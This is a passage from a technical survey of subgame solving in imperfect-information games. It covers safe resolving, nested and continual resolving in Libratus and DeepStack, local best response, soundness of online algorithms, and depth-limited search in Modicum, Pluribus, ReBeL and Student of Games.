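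Kubíček and colleagues assume that the opponent occasionally makes a mistake in the decisions that the gadget adds. Each action there must have at least a tiny probability, set in proportion to a chosen prior, and the solution is the limit as these minimum probabilities approach zero. The resulting gadget game sequential equilibrium requires sensible play even against hands with which the opponent would rather leave. They prove that for any ordinary equilibrium of the gadget, some equilibrium of this kind does at least as well against each of the opponent's starting holdings.

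They recommend taking the prior from the blueprint, so that mistakes are assumed to be most likely with the hands the opponent most often brings into the subgame under the blueprint. Unsafe solving relies on the same information, but here that information only helps to choose between strategies that are already safe.

The choice of prior can matter a good deal. In the Coin Toss blueprint, player 1 chooses Play more often with Heads than with Tails. With this blueprint as the prior, the refined resolving gadget gives player 2 a strategy of guessing Heads 3/4 of the time and Tails 1/4, and player 1 can still average 0.5. With a prior that put more weight on Tails, player 2 would guess each side half the time, and player 1 could average at most 0.25.

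No prior can help if the limits rule out every good strategy. Suppose player 2's blueprint in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Player 1's stored value for scissors is then −1, and player 2 can hold it there only by always playing rock. Counting gifts in full would fix this example. Paper is worth 1 to player 1 against the blueprint, so player 1 gives up 1 by choosing rock and 2 by choosing scissors. Adding these gifts raises all three limits to 1, and Reach-Maxmargin then mixes the three options equally.

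Kubíček and colleagues also show that resolving can do better than Maxmargin even when the values are exact, contrary to the common view that Maxmargin is always an improvement. Every Maxmargin solution also solves the resolving gadget, but Maxmargin can exclude better ones, as it does in Coin Toss. The developers of DeepStack, a poker program, had noticed that resolving worked better in early experiments, but researchers often blamed such results on inaccurate value estimates.

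The experiments used small versions of Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a bidding game played with cards. For each game, Kubíček and colleagues produced 25 blueprints by stopping CFR at different points and generated another 20 randomly. Using a prior often reduced exploitability, in some cases by more than half, and did not increase it. The gains were larger for resolving than for Maxmargin. Without a prior, Maxmargin often did better than resolving, but in Leduc resolving did better when both used a prior.

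Unsafe solving again did well with poor blueprints but worse as they improved. Resolving with the blueprint as its prior performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee. CFR needed more iterations to reach the refined equilibrium, but stopping early gave results no worse than using no prior.

Kubíček and colleagues also had the methods play each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, using learned value estimates instead of searching to the end of the game. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and Maxmargin did badly, while in Liar's Dice it was the other way round. Resolving with the blueprint prior did well in both. They have not yet tested the refinement in Texas hold'em or combined it with gifts.

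## Solving again at every decision

The methods described so far solve a subgame once and then follow the result to the end of the hand. In no-limit hold'em, an opponent can bet an amount that the solution doesn't cover. Two programs from 2016 and 2017, DeepStack and Libratus, handle this by solving again during the hand. Libratus starts from a blueprint for the whole game, while DeepStack works without one.

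### Bets missing from the blueprint

When an opponent bet an amount that was not in the blueprint, earlier programs treated it as a nearby size that was, a method called action translation. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm point out that a bet of 150, for example, probably needs a different response than a bet of 100 or 200. Including more sizes helps, but the blueprint soon takes too long to compute.

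Nested subgame solving replaces the rounding. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds a subgame that starts just after it, solves that subgame and adds the solution to the blueprint. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process from there.

The gadget game needs a payoff for leaving, but the blueprint has no strategy after this bet from which to calculate one. For each hand the opponent could hold, the program therefore uses the value of the best action the blueprint lists. Suppose that with some hand, checking would earn the opponent 30 chips and betting the pot would earn 40. The program then looks for a strategy that limits the unlisted bet to 40 chips with that hand, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing it. This can fail if the unlisted bet is better than every listed action. According to *Safe and Nested Subgame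 Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, the estimates are generally close if the blueprint includes a few near-optimal bet sizes.

Unsafe solving needs a larger subgame when the opponent makes a bet that isn't in the blueprint. It relies on the opponent's range, which the program can't calculate after such a bet because the blueprint has no probability for it. The program has to go back to the decision before the bet, add the new size there and solve from that point. If the bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game again.

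The same paper tested these methods in flop hold'em without card abstraction. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, and the other player's blueprint did not include the 0.75 size.

| Response to the missing bet | Where the new subgame starts | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Action translation | no new subgame | 1,465 |
| Resolving | after the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | before the bet | 149.2 |
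| Unsafe solving | before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | after the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | after the bet | 119.1 |

Every form of solving cut exploitability to about a tenth of its level with rounding, and the differences between them were small by comparison. The safe methods used estimated values here, so their full guarantee did not apply.

### Libratus

Libratus combines nested solving with a blueprint that is detailed early in the hand and coarse later. In the first two betting rounds, the blueprint distinguishes every hand. In the third it sorts 55 million possibilities into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. In those last two rounds, Libratus uses the blueprint only to estimate what the opponent should expect to earn with each hand, never to choose its own actions.

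When play reaches the third betting round, or earlier if little of the game remains, Libratus solves the rest of the hand with no card abstraction. It solves again after each later bet by the opponent. In the first solve, it also changes its own bet sizes, so opponents have to keep adjusting.

Libratus usually still rounds bets in the first two rounds, because solving during play that early would need a heavy abstraction and would probably not improve on the blueprint. To keep the rounding errors small, Brown and Sandholm gave the blueprint many bet sizes in those rounds. During the 2017 match, Libratus also extended the blueprint overnight. It picked first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint, computed responses to them, and added the responses that were ready by morning.

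Brown and Sandholm tested the parts of Libratus separately against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand. With nested solving, Libratus won by 59 ± 28 when it was limited to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, and by 63 ± 28 when it could use others. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on using bet sizes missing from Baby Tartanian8's abstraction.

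In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialize in heads-up no-limit hold'em, with $200,000 in prizes for the humans. It won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each player individually. If we treat the hands as independent, the probability of winning by this much through luck is about 0.0002.

### Continual resolving in DeepStack

DeepStack solves the remaining game every time it has to act, uses the solution for one action and then discards it. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual resolving. Between decisions the program keeps only two vectors:

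- its own range, which gives the probability of each hand it could hold
- a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent could hold

These vectors are all that the resolving gadget needs to know about earlier play, since it doesn't use the opponent's range.

At the start of a game, DeepStack's range gives every hand the same probability. The opponent's values are what a player can expect from being dealt each hand, and the program calculates them by running its solver from the beginning of the game. Three rules then keep the vectors up to date:

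- **DeepStack acts.** It updates its range with Bayes' rule, using the probability of that action with each possible hand. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the new solution gives after the action.
- **A shared card appears.** It replaces the opponent's values with those that the last solution gives for that card. It sets the probability of any hand containing the card to zero and rescales the rest.
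- **The opponent acts.** It changes nothing.

Under the last rule, the values don't need to change because, before the opponent acts, the value stored for each hand is already the value of the best action with it. Suppose calling with some hand is worth 75 and raising is worth 60, and the opponent raises. DeepStack can let the raise be worth up to 75 without making the opponent better off than calling would have. If raising was the best action, the stored value is the value of raising. The gadget accounts for what can be inferred about the opponent's cards from a raise by letting the opponent choose, hand by hand, whether to enter the subgame.

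The difference of 15 is a gift in the sense used for Reach solving, and the rule counts it in full. DeepStack can lose gifts from earlier in the hand when it replaces the values after its own action or a new card. Brown and Sandholm list this as a difference from Libratus, which also accounts for the opponent's earlier mistakes.

More generally, the stored value for each of the opponent's hands must lie between two limits. It must be at least as high as what the opponent can get with that hand in the current public state against the old strategy, or there may be no strategy that holds the opponent to the stored values. It must also be no higher than what the opponent could already have secured with that hand by choosing the best action on the way to this state, or the new strategy could make it profitable for the opponent to reach it. Moravčík and colleagues prove that values between these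 limits are enough, so a program doesn't have to store the exact values of the old strategy.

### One hand, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. Each player has put 50 chips in the pot, and the three cards of the flop are on the table. We consider three possible hands for the program (two Aces, the King and Queen of spades, or a Seven and a Six) and three hand strengths for the opponent. The values are the opponent's average results in chips, and we ignore how each player's cards affect the odds of the other's.

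| Event | Program's range (Aces / King–Queen / Seven–Six) | Opponent's values (strong / medium / weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Program is about to act | 20%, 30%, 50% | 60, 0, −40 |
| Program bets 50 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 75, −10, −50 |
| Opponent raises by 170 | 30%, 30%, 40% | 75, −10, −50 |
| Program calls | 60%, 30%, 10% | 50, −120, −200 |
| The King of spades appears | 86%, 0%, 14% | 20, −150, −230 |

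The program holds the Aces, but it solves for all three hands because the opponent can't see which one it has. Its first solution bets the Aces 90% of the time, the King–Queen 60% and the Seven–Six 48%. Multiplying these betting frequencies by the original range gives 18%, 18% and 24%, which rescale to 30%, 30% and 40%. An opponent with a weak hand does best to fold to the bet and lose the 50 chips already in the pot.

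The opponent instead raises by 170, a size that the first solution did not include. Both vectors stay the same, and the program solves again from the real raise. The new solution always calls with the Aces, calls half the time with the King–Queen and an eighth of the time with the Seven–Six, and otherwise folds. Overall, it calls half the time. If it folds, the opponent wins the 100 chips the program has put in. Raising with a weak hand is therefore worth

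$$\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12(-200)=-50,$$

which is the same as folding. The same calculation gives −10 for a medium hand and 75 for a strong one, so all three values are within the limits.

The King of spades then rules out the King–Queen, so the remaining 60% and 10% rescale to 86% and 14%. If the program acts next, it solves again from the last row of the table.

### Where DeepStack departs from the theory

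Early in a hand, solving to the end is too slow, so DeepStack usually looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond it. It also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This leaves about 10 million decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds.

The opponent can still bet any amount, because the next solve starts from the actual bet, but the stored values come from a solution that may not have included that bet. If the bet is better for the opponent than any bet in the solution, the stored values are too low and the first condition fails. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out actions voids their proof that play gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Nested solving depends on its listed bet sizes in the same way.

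DeepStack also stores the values that the opponent gets in the solver's own solution, whereas the proof uses best-response values. In early tests on smaller games, this generally made the strategies less exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that best-response values would loosen the limits from one decision to the next, because each inexact solve gives a best-responding opponent a little more. In their explanation, the solver's values offset this because the opponent in its solution plays slightly worse than a best response.

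For the first action of a betting round, DeepStack also uses an estimate of the opponent's range to speed up the solver. If the opponent has already acted in that round, DeepStack mixes the estimate with a uniform range, which keeps the guarantee. If DeepStack acts first, it makes the opponent enter the subgame 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate, which gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

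### The match against professionals

Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professional players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. Each had four weeks in November and December 2016 to play 3,000 games, with prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars for the top three. They played 44,852 games in total, and DeepStack won by an average of 492 mbb per game.

Luck makes this figure imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. Moravčík and colleagues also used AIVAT, a method that subtracts the estimated effect of lucky cards and of DeepStack's own random choices. The correction averages zero, so it favors neither side, and it reduced the standard deviation by 85%. The adjusted result was 486 ± 40.

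Only 11 players finished all 3,000 games, and DeepStack beat them by an adjusted average of 394 mbb per game. Its lead was statistically significant against all of them except Martin Sturc, the top-ranked player. Sturc finished ahead by 515 mbb per game in actual chips, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead of him by 70 ± 119.

Schmid, who helped develop DeepStack, calls it the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, while *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* says Libratus was the first to beat top humans. Both claims can be true because DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm add that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs head to head. The matches against humans also don't measure either program's exploitability.

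### Local best response

No one can compute an exact best response in full no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, developed a test called local best response (LBR) that takes less computation. LBR has access to the tested program's action probabilities for every hand, so it can use Bayes' rule to track the program's exact range.

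At each decision, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again after its current action. It calculates its chance of winning against the program's range and gives each possible bet or raise $a$ the value

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\bigl[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is what LBR must pay to call, $f$ is the chance that the program folds and $w$ is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. Folding is worth 0. LBR compares these options with calling and picks the best. The test then plays many hands in this way and reports LBR's average winnings.

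LBR follows the rules of poker, so a true best response wins at least as much. If LBR wins 3,000 mbb per hand, the program's exploitability is at least that much. A program that beats LBR might still lose to a better opponent.

Lisý and Bowling give an example in which LBR wins much less than the best response. Against a player who always calls, the best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting until all the cards are dealt, then going all-in whenever it is more likely than not to win. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if more cards are to come, and wins only 34 big blinds per hand. It wins 49 if it may bet only in the last two rounds.

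They also tested a large program without card abstraction that could bet only the pot or all-in. A full best response using the same two bet sizes won 90 mbb per hand from it, but LBR lost 536. When LBR could choose from 56 betting options in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

LBR lost to DeepStack in four tests with different betting options, by between 383 and 775 mbb per game. In one of these tests, LBR could bet on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks. LBR won thousands of mbb from the leading abstraction-based programs, so its losses to DeepStack are good evidence that DeepStack avoids those programs' largest flaws. But the losses put no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, and the only lower bound they give is zero.

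### Continual resolving outside poker

After the deal in poker, everyone sees every action, and only one player acts in each public state. In other games, a player may move several times before any new public information appears, or may not know who has just moved. Šustr and colleagues adapted continual resolving to such games. Their version keeps a list of the public states for which it already has a strategy and solves again only when play reaches a state not on the list. While solving, it estimates the opponent's values at every public state where it might need to solve next.

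They prove that errors at most add up over a game. After $N$ solves, exploitability is no more than

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\epsilon^{v}_{n-1}+\epsilon^{R}_{n}\right),$$

where $\epsilon^{R}_{n}$ is the exploitability of the $n$th solution in its gadget game and $\epsilon^{v}_{n-1}$ is the total error in the opponent's values that the program used to build that gadget.

Monte Carlo continual resolving uses a sampling version of CFR as its solver and needs no value network. Each iteration follows a single path through the game instead of visiting the whole tree. With high probability, the program's exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations.

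The method needs good estimates of the opponent's values before the solver has found a good strategy. In small versions of Liar's Dice and poker, the estimates settled long before exploitability became low. In larger games such as Goofspiel, they were still improving slowly when a typical time limit would have run out.

Monte Carlo continual resolving had mixed results when Šustr and colleagues tested it. It was less exploitable than sampling the whole game in Liar's Dice, but more exploitable in Goofspiel. In direct matches it was at least as good as whole-game sampling in every game except phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks. The only public information in that game is how many moves the players have made, so a subgame contains every position with that number of moves, and resolving leaves out hardly anything. A tree search with no equilibrium guarantee beat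 continual resolving in every game except the small version of Liar's Dice, though such a search can itself be highly exploitable.

### When a strategy made during play is sound

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, but a program that computes its strategy during play might compute different strategies for the same situation in different games. Researchers used to evaluate such a program by recording what it would do in every situation, combining the results into one strategy and computing that strategy's exploitability. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) show in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* that this method can give the wrong answer.

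Their example is a guessing game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses Heads or Tails. Then a public random event occurs, say a red or blue light, and player 2 chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The light doesn't affect the payoffs, but player 2 can respond to it. Any strategy for player 2 is in equilibrium if the probabilities of Heads after red and after blue average one half.

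Suppose player 2 is a program that chooses Heads the first time it plays, whichever light comes on, and remembers that choice for that light. When the other light first comes on, it chooses Tails and remembers that too. If we ask for its choice after each light in turn, we get Heads for one and Tails for the other, which is an equilibrium strategy. But a player 1 who knows the program can choose Heads in the first game and be certain to win.

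Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness over repeated games. An algorithm is $\epsilon$-sound if, against every opponent and over any number of games, its expected average result is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium. Because this is hard to check directly, they also define three levels of consistency with an equilibrium:

- **Local consistency:** each decision, taken alone, agrees with some equilibrium.
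- **Global consistency:** after any series of games, there is one equilibrium that agrees with all the decisions made in them.
- **Strong global consistency:** the algorithm follows one equilibrium that is the same however the games go.

Local consistency guarantees very little when information is hidden. In the guessing game, always choosing Heads after red belongs to one equilibrium, and choosing Heads half the time after blue belongs to another. If player 2 combines them, player 2 chooses Heads 75% of the time, and player 1 can win 0.5 per game on average by always choosing Heads. In perfect-information games, by contrast, local consistency with subgame-perfect equilibria is enough for soundness.

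The program that remembers its choices is globally consistent. It can be certain to lose its first game, but after that its choices fit an equilibrium, so its average loss shrinks toward zero over more games. Only strong global consistency guarantees soundness from the first game. It also makes the old measurement method valid, because one fixed strategy describes everything the algorithm does.

This distinction matters for Online Outcome Sampling, an earlier algorithm that samples the whole game but concentrates on the current situation. The 2019 paper on Monte Carlo continual resolving called the algorithm theoretically sound. The later work found that it is only locally consistent, because concentrating on different situations can lead the solver to different equilibria. In a test on the guessing game, the separate solutions each had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy assembled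 from them still had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations. Šustr and colleagues chose starting conditions that made the solutions likely to differ, so the test shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often.

Safe continual resolving avoids the problem because the stored range and values tie each new solution to the earlier ones. Šustr and colleagues classify both DeepStack and Libratus as strongly globally consistent. The label fits DeepStack because its fixed calculation produces the same probabilities whenever the same situation arises. However, because DeepStack restricts bet sizes, its strategy has not been proven to be close to equilibrium. The label fits Libratus's solving method better than the program that played in 2017, which changed its bet sizes between hands and its blueprint overnight.

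## What to put at the edge of a limited search

Early in a no-limit hold'em hand, a program doesn't have time to solve the rest of the game, so it has to stop searching at some depth. Chess programs have the same problem, so they estimate the value of each position at the edge of the search and treat it as the final result. In a game with hidden information, this method can fail even if every value is exact.

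### Why one number per position fails

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice secret. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mixture, player 1 earns

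- $-0.4+2(0.2)=0$ with rock
- $0.4-2(0.2)=0$ with paper
- $-2(0.4)+2(0.4)=0$ with scissors.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors gives the same three zeros, so a program that looks one move ahead has no basis for playing 40/40/20 here instead of mixing equally. Mixing equally would lose an average of 1/3 per game to an opponent who always chose rock.

The zeros are correct only if player 2 keeps playing the equilibrium mixture. But player 2's best reply depends on how often player 1 chooses each option, so the value of a position at the edge depends on the very strategy being computed. Researchers have handled this either by making the values depend on both players' ranges or by letting the opponent choose how to play the rest of the game.

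### Values that depend on the ranges

CFR-D calculates subgame values for the current ranges, but it has to solve every subgame in every iteration. DeepStack replaces most of that work with a learned function. The function takes a public state and both players' ranges, and estimates a counterfactual value for each private holding of each player.

In the doubled-stakes game, player 1's secret choice is the private holding. If the solver starts player 1 with an equal mixture of the three moves, player 2's best reply is rock, so an exact value function returns 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −2 for scissors. Regret matching then shifts player 1 to 20% rock and 80% paper. Player 2's best reply is now scissors, and the values become 2, −2 and 0. Player 1's strategy keeps changing, but its average approaches 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

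The separate values also tell the solver how to change a range. Close to the equal mixture, player 1's overall value is $p-2s$, where $p$ and $s$ are the probabilities of paper and scissors. Its slope is 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −2 for scissors, which are exactly the three values that the function returned. Brown and colleagues, who developed a later poker program called ReBeL, prove that this relationship holds in every two-player zero-sum game. (Where the slope jumps, the values give one of several valid slopes.)

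### DeepStack's networks

On the first two betting rounds, DeepStack uses neural networks to estimate the values after the next shared card or cards. It has to query the network again in every iteration of the solver because the ranges change each time. Moravčík and colleagues calculate that limiting the search to four actions reduces it from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, even before DeepStack restricts the bet sizes.

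The networks take as input the pot size, as a fraction of the players' stacks, and both players' ranges. DeepStack first sorts each player's possible hands into 1,000 groups, taking the face-up cards into account, so the input is 2,001 numbers. Seven layers of 500 units then produce the values as fractions of the pot.

In a zero-sum game, the two players' average values must add up to zero, but a network's raw estimates may not. DeepStack therefore averages each player's values, weighted by that player's range, and subtracts half the sum of the two averages from every value. For example, if the averages are 0.30 and −0.26 of the pot, their sum is 0.04, so subtracting 0.02 from every value changes the averages to 0.28 and −0.28.

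Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks from the later rounds backwards:

1. For the turn, they solved 10 million random games starting just after the fourth shared card. Players could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. This took more than 175 years of processor time, spread over 6,144 processor cores.
2. For the flop, they solved 1 million random games, using the finished turn network to supply the values at the edge.
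3. A smaller network for the first betting round learned the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops. DeepStack uses it only to speed up early iterations.

The training games had to include unusual ranges, because a solver can try strange strategies before it finds a good one. To generate a range, Moravčík and colleagues ordered the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until every hand had a probability.

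On new situations, the average error was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. These figures use Huber loss, which gives small errors less weight than large ones. The flop network's error on its training examples was only 0.008, which suggests that a million examples were too few.

Grouping the hands also loses information. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Hopner and Loza Mencía, 2018) compared DeepStack's kind of grouping with a network that received the probabilities of all 1,326 hands directly. The error on new turn situations looked smaller with grouping (0.010 compared with 0.014), but converting the group values back to values for real hands raised it to 0.030, about twice the error of the direct method. The paper used only 300,000 solved games, so the result might differ with DeepStack's 10 million.

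### What DeepStack's theorem guarantees

Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the values at the edge have an error below $\epsilon$ and each solve runs for $T$ iterations, exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. A more detailed version covers a game in which the program re-solves $d$ times after its initial solve:

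$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon.$$

Running the solver longer shrinks only the first term, so better play eventually requires a better network. The theorem also gives no useful figure for hold'em, because $k$ grows with the number of information sets in the search. Nor does it strictly apply to DeepStack as it played the professionals, because the program considers only a few bet sizes.

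Moravčík and colleagues measured how much a short list of bets distorts the values, using 100 random situations on the last betting round. Their reference solution allowed nine bet sizes and used 4,000 iterations. With the same nine sizes but only 1,000 iterations, the total error was 18 mbb. Allowing only a pot-sized bet and all-in raised the error to 26 mbb but made the game about nine times smaller. The choice of size mattered more than the number of sizes, since replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the error to 58 mbb.

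Schmid and colleagues criticize how the theorem measures $\epsilon$, using the example of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 2 wins by choosing the opposite. Suppose player 1 chooses heads 50.1% of the time. Player 2's only exact best reply is to always choose tails, which makes heads worth −1 to player 1 and tails worth 1. A network that estimated 0 for both would have a total error of 2, the largest payoff difference in the game. Yet these zeros are exactly right if player 2 chooses heads and tails equally often, which lowers player 2's expected payoff by only 0.002. Schmid and colleagues therefore count an estimate as good if it is close to the values of some nearly optimal strategy. This also means a network does not have to learn the sudden jump in values at exactly 50%.

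### Supremus and a rebuilt DeepStack

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, rebuilt DeepStack and played it against Slumbot. The rebuilt program lost by 63 ± 40 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands, where 40 is one standard error. The loss could be bad luck, but it is clearly not what we would expect from a much stronger program.

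A poor copy of DeepStack is unlikely to explain this result. The rebuilt flop and turn networks had lower errors than the published ones, and the program's opening decisions were similar to DeepStack's. It also beat local best response (LBR) by 536 mbb per hand, compared with 428 for the original under the same settings. LBR had won thousands of mbb per hand from a 2016 version of Slumbot. A program can therefore be hard for LBR to exploit and still fail to beat an opponent that LBR exploits easily.

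Zarick and colleagues then built Supremus, which keeps DeepStack's basic design but has several improvements:

- It uses a faster-converging version of CFR that ignores the first 100 iterations when averaging.
- It runs entirely on a graphics card and completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, over six times faster than DeepStack.
- It considers more bet sizes for its next action.
- It also has a network for the last betting round, so it doesn't have to search through that round when deciding what to do on the turn.
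- Its networks learned from far more examples: 50 million for the river, 20 million for the turn and 5 million for the flop.

The flop network's error on new situations fell to 0.011, about a third of DeepStack's. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb per hand and LBR by 951 ± 96. These results show that DeepStack's approach can produce a very strong program, but not which changes mattered most, because the matches tested them all together.

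### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos avoid using ranges as an input. At the edge of the search, the opponent chooses a strategy for the rest of the game from a list. Each position at the edge has one value for each strategy on the list. The opponent has to make the same choice at all positions they cannot tell apart, since otherwise their choice could depend on information they don't have.

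In the doubled-stakes game, player 2 could choose from a list of three strategies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. These choices restore the real payoffs, so the search finds the 40/40/20 mixture. If the list instead has only the equilibrium mixture, always rock and always paper, then always playing paper looks safe for player 1, although scissors would beat it. The list has to include, for each mistake the searcher might make, a strategy that punishes it.

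Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that a complete list is enough to find an equilibrium strategy for the part of the game being searched. Their proof assumes that the searching player has followed an equilibrium strategy so far and will follow it beyond the edge. The result requires the value of each edge position against every non-random strategy of the opponent. If the search starts partway through the game, it also requires the opponent's best-response values at the point where the search starts, as in resolving.

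Real games have far too many strategies to list, but a short list still gives the opponent many options, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. With ten strategies and 100 information sets at the edge, the opponent has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos create the list in two ways, both starting from a blueprint. One is to bias the blueprint towards a particular action. For example, if the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, multiplying the folding probability by 10 and rescaling gives about 53%, 32% and 16%. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the biased strategy would still be a best response to it, because a player mixes only between equally good actions.

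The other way starts with only the blueprint on the list. The program solves the limited search, computes an approximate best response to the resulting strategy, adds that response to the list and repeats. Because the blueprint isn't perfect, some of these responses do better against it than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does. This might make the program play too cautiously, so it can lower the values of those responses.

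In a test in flop hold'em, the opponent opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, which the blueprint did not include. With one value per position, the search produced a more exploitable strategy than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. With more values it did much better than rounding, and with 16 it came close to a strategy computed with the bet included from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times as large.

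### Modicum and Pluribus

Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the method in Modicum, a program for full no-limit hold'em. Modicum lets the opponent choose among ten strategies at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. The four are the blueprint and three versions of it biased towards folding, calling and raising. From the third round on, Modicum solves to the end of the hand. The table shows its average winnings in mbb per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

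| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Most of the improvement against Baby Tartanian8 came from searching at all, but the extra values turned a small loss into a small win. Against Slumbot, the difference between one value and several was within the margin of error.

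Modicum's strategy took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8, and the program can play on an ordinary four-core processor. Brown, Sandholm and Amos say DeepStack's training took more than a million core hours because its networks have to learn equilibrium values for every possible pair of ranges, whereas Modicum only needs the values of a few strategies against one blueprint. Modicum's values also stay the same throughout a solve, so the program needs to look up each position only once. This makes the method compatible with sampling versions of CFR, which may change the strategy millions of times.

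The method's main disadvantage is that it needs a good blueprint before it can start. Solving time also grows in proportion to the number of strategies on the list, whereas a network that uses ranges can become more accurate without slowing the search.

Pluribus, the six-player program, gives this choice to every player. As Brown and colleagues describe it, each player picks from a set of precomputed strategies at the edge of the search, and the position's value to each player is what that player would earn if everyone followed their chosen strategies. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that a very small number of strategies is enough for strong play in practice, including in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, where the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies.

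In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), both sides again choose from lists, so each position at the edge has a table of values instead of a single value. The goal is to exploit opponents' mistakes later in the game, which a method cannot plan for if it assumes perfect play beyond the edge.

### ReBeL

Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, because most of the situations would never occur in a real game. ReBeL learns from situations that come up when it plays itself. It repeats the following steps until the game ends:

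1. It solves a limited search from the current public state and ranges, using its network for the values at the edge.
2. It adds the resulting values at the start of the search to the network's training data.
3. It picks a random iteration of the solver and uses the strategy from that iteration to choose a position at the edge. One player occasionally makes random moves so that the training covers more situations.
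4. It starts a new search from that position, with the ranges from the same iteration.

At first the network's values are poor, but searches near the end of the game reach real results. Better values for these late positions improve searches slightly earlier in the game, and the improvement gradually spreads back to the start. Brown and colleagues prove that with an idealized network that remembers every value exactly, the error for any situation that can occur in play shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations per search.

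ReBeL can also play safely without a gadget game, by stopping the solver at a random iteration and playing the strategy from that iteration. Suppose it is player 2 in the doubled-stakes game and calculates that player 1 chooses rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper is then a best reply, but player 1 could exploit it by always playing scissors. The strategy from the random iteration may well be "always rock", which is fine as long as ReBeL plays rock 40% of the time overall. Even if the opponent knows the algorithm, it does not know which iteration was picked. Brown and colleagues prove that play approaches equilibrium as the network becomes more accurate and the solver runs longer.

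In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb per hand, Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4, and Dong Kim by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands. Kim had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus. The ± ranges are one standard deviation. In three small versions of Liar's Dice, ReBeL's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024. CFR reached 0.001 to 0.002 by solving the whole game, which isn't feasible in the larger games ReBeL is meant for.

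Brown and colleagues also trained a network on random ranges in a shortened form of hold'em, and it learned nothing useful. But Supremus learned from random situations and beat Slumbot by a larger margin than ReBeL did. Supremus had tens of millions of examples and used poker-specific hand groups, so random training can work when researchers know enough about the game to make the task easier.

### Student of Games

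Schmid and colleagues designed Student of Games as a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It starts with a small search tree and alternates between running CFR on it and adding new public states. To decide where to add them, it simulates play from the current situation, choosing moves partly by the current CFR strategy and partly by the network's recommendations. At each step it adds only the most promising move in chess and Go, where one good move is enough, but every move in poker and Scotland Yard, where good play may require choosing randomly among several.

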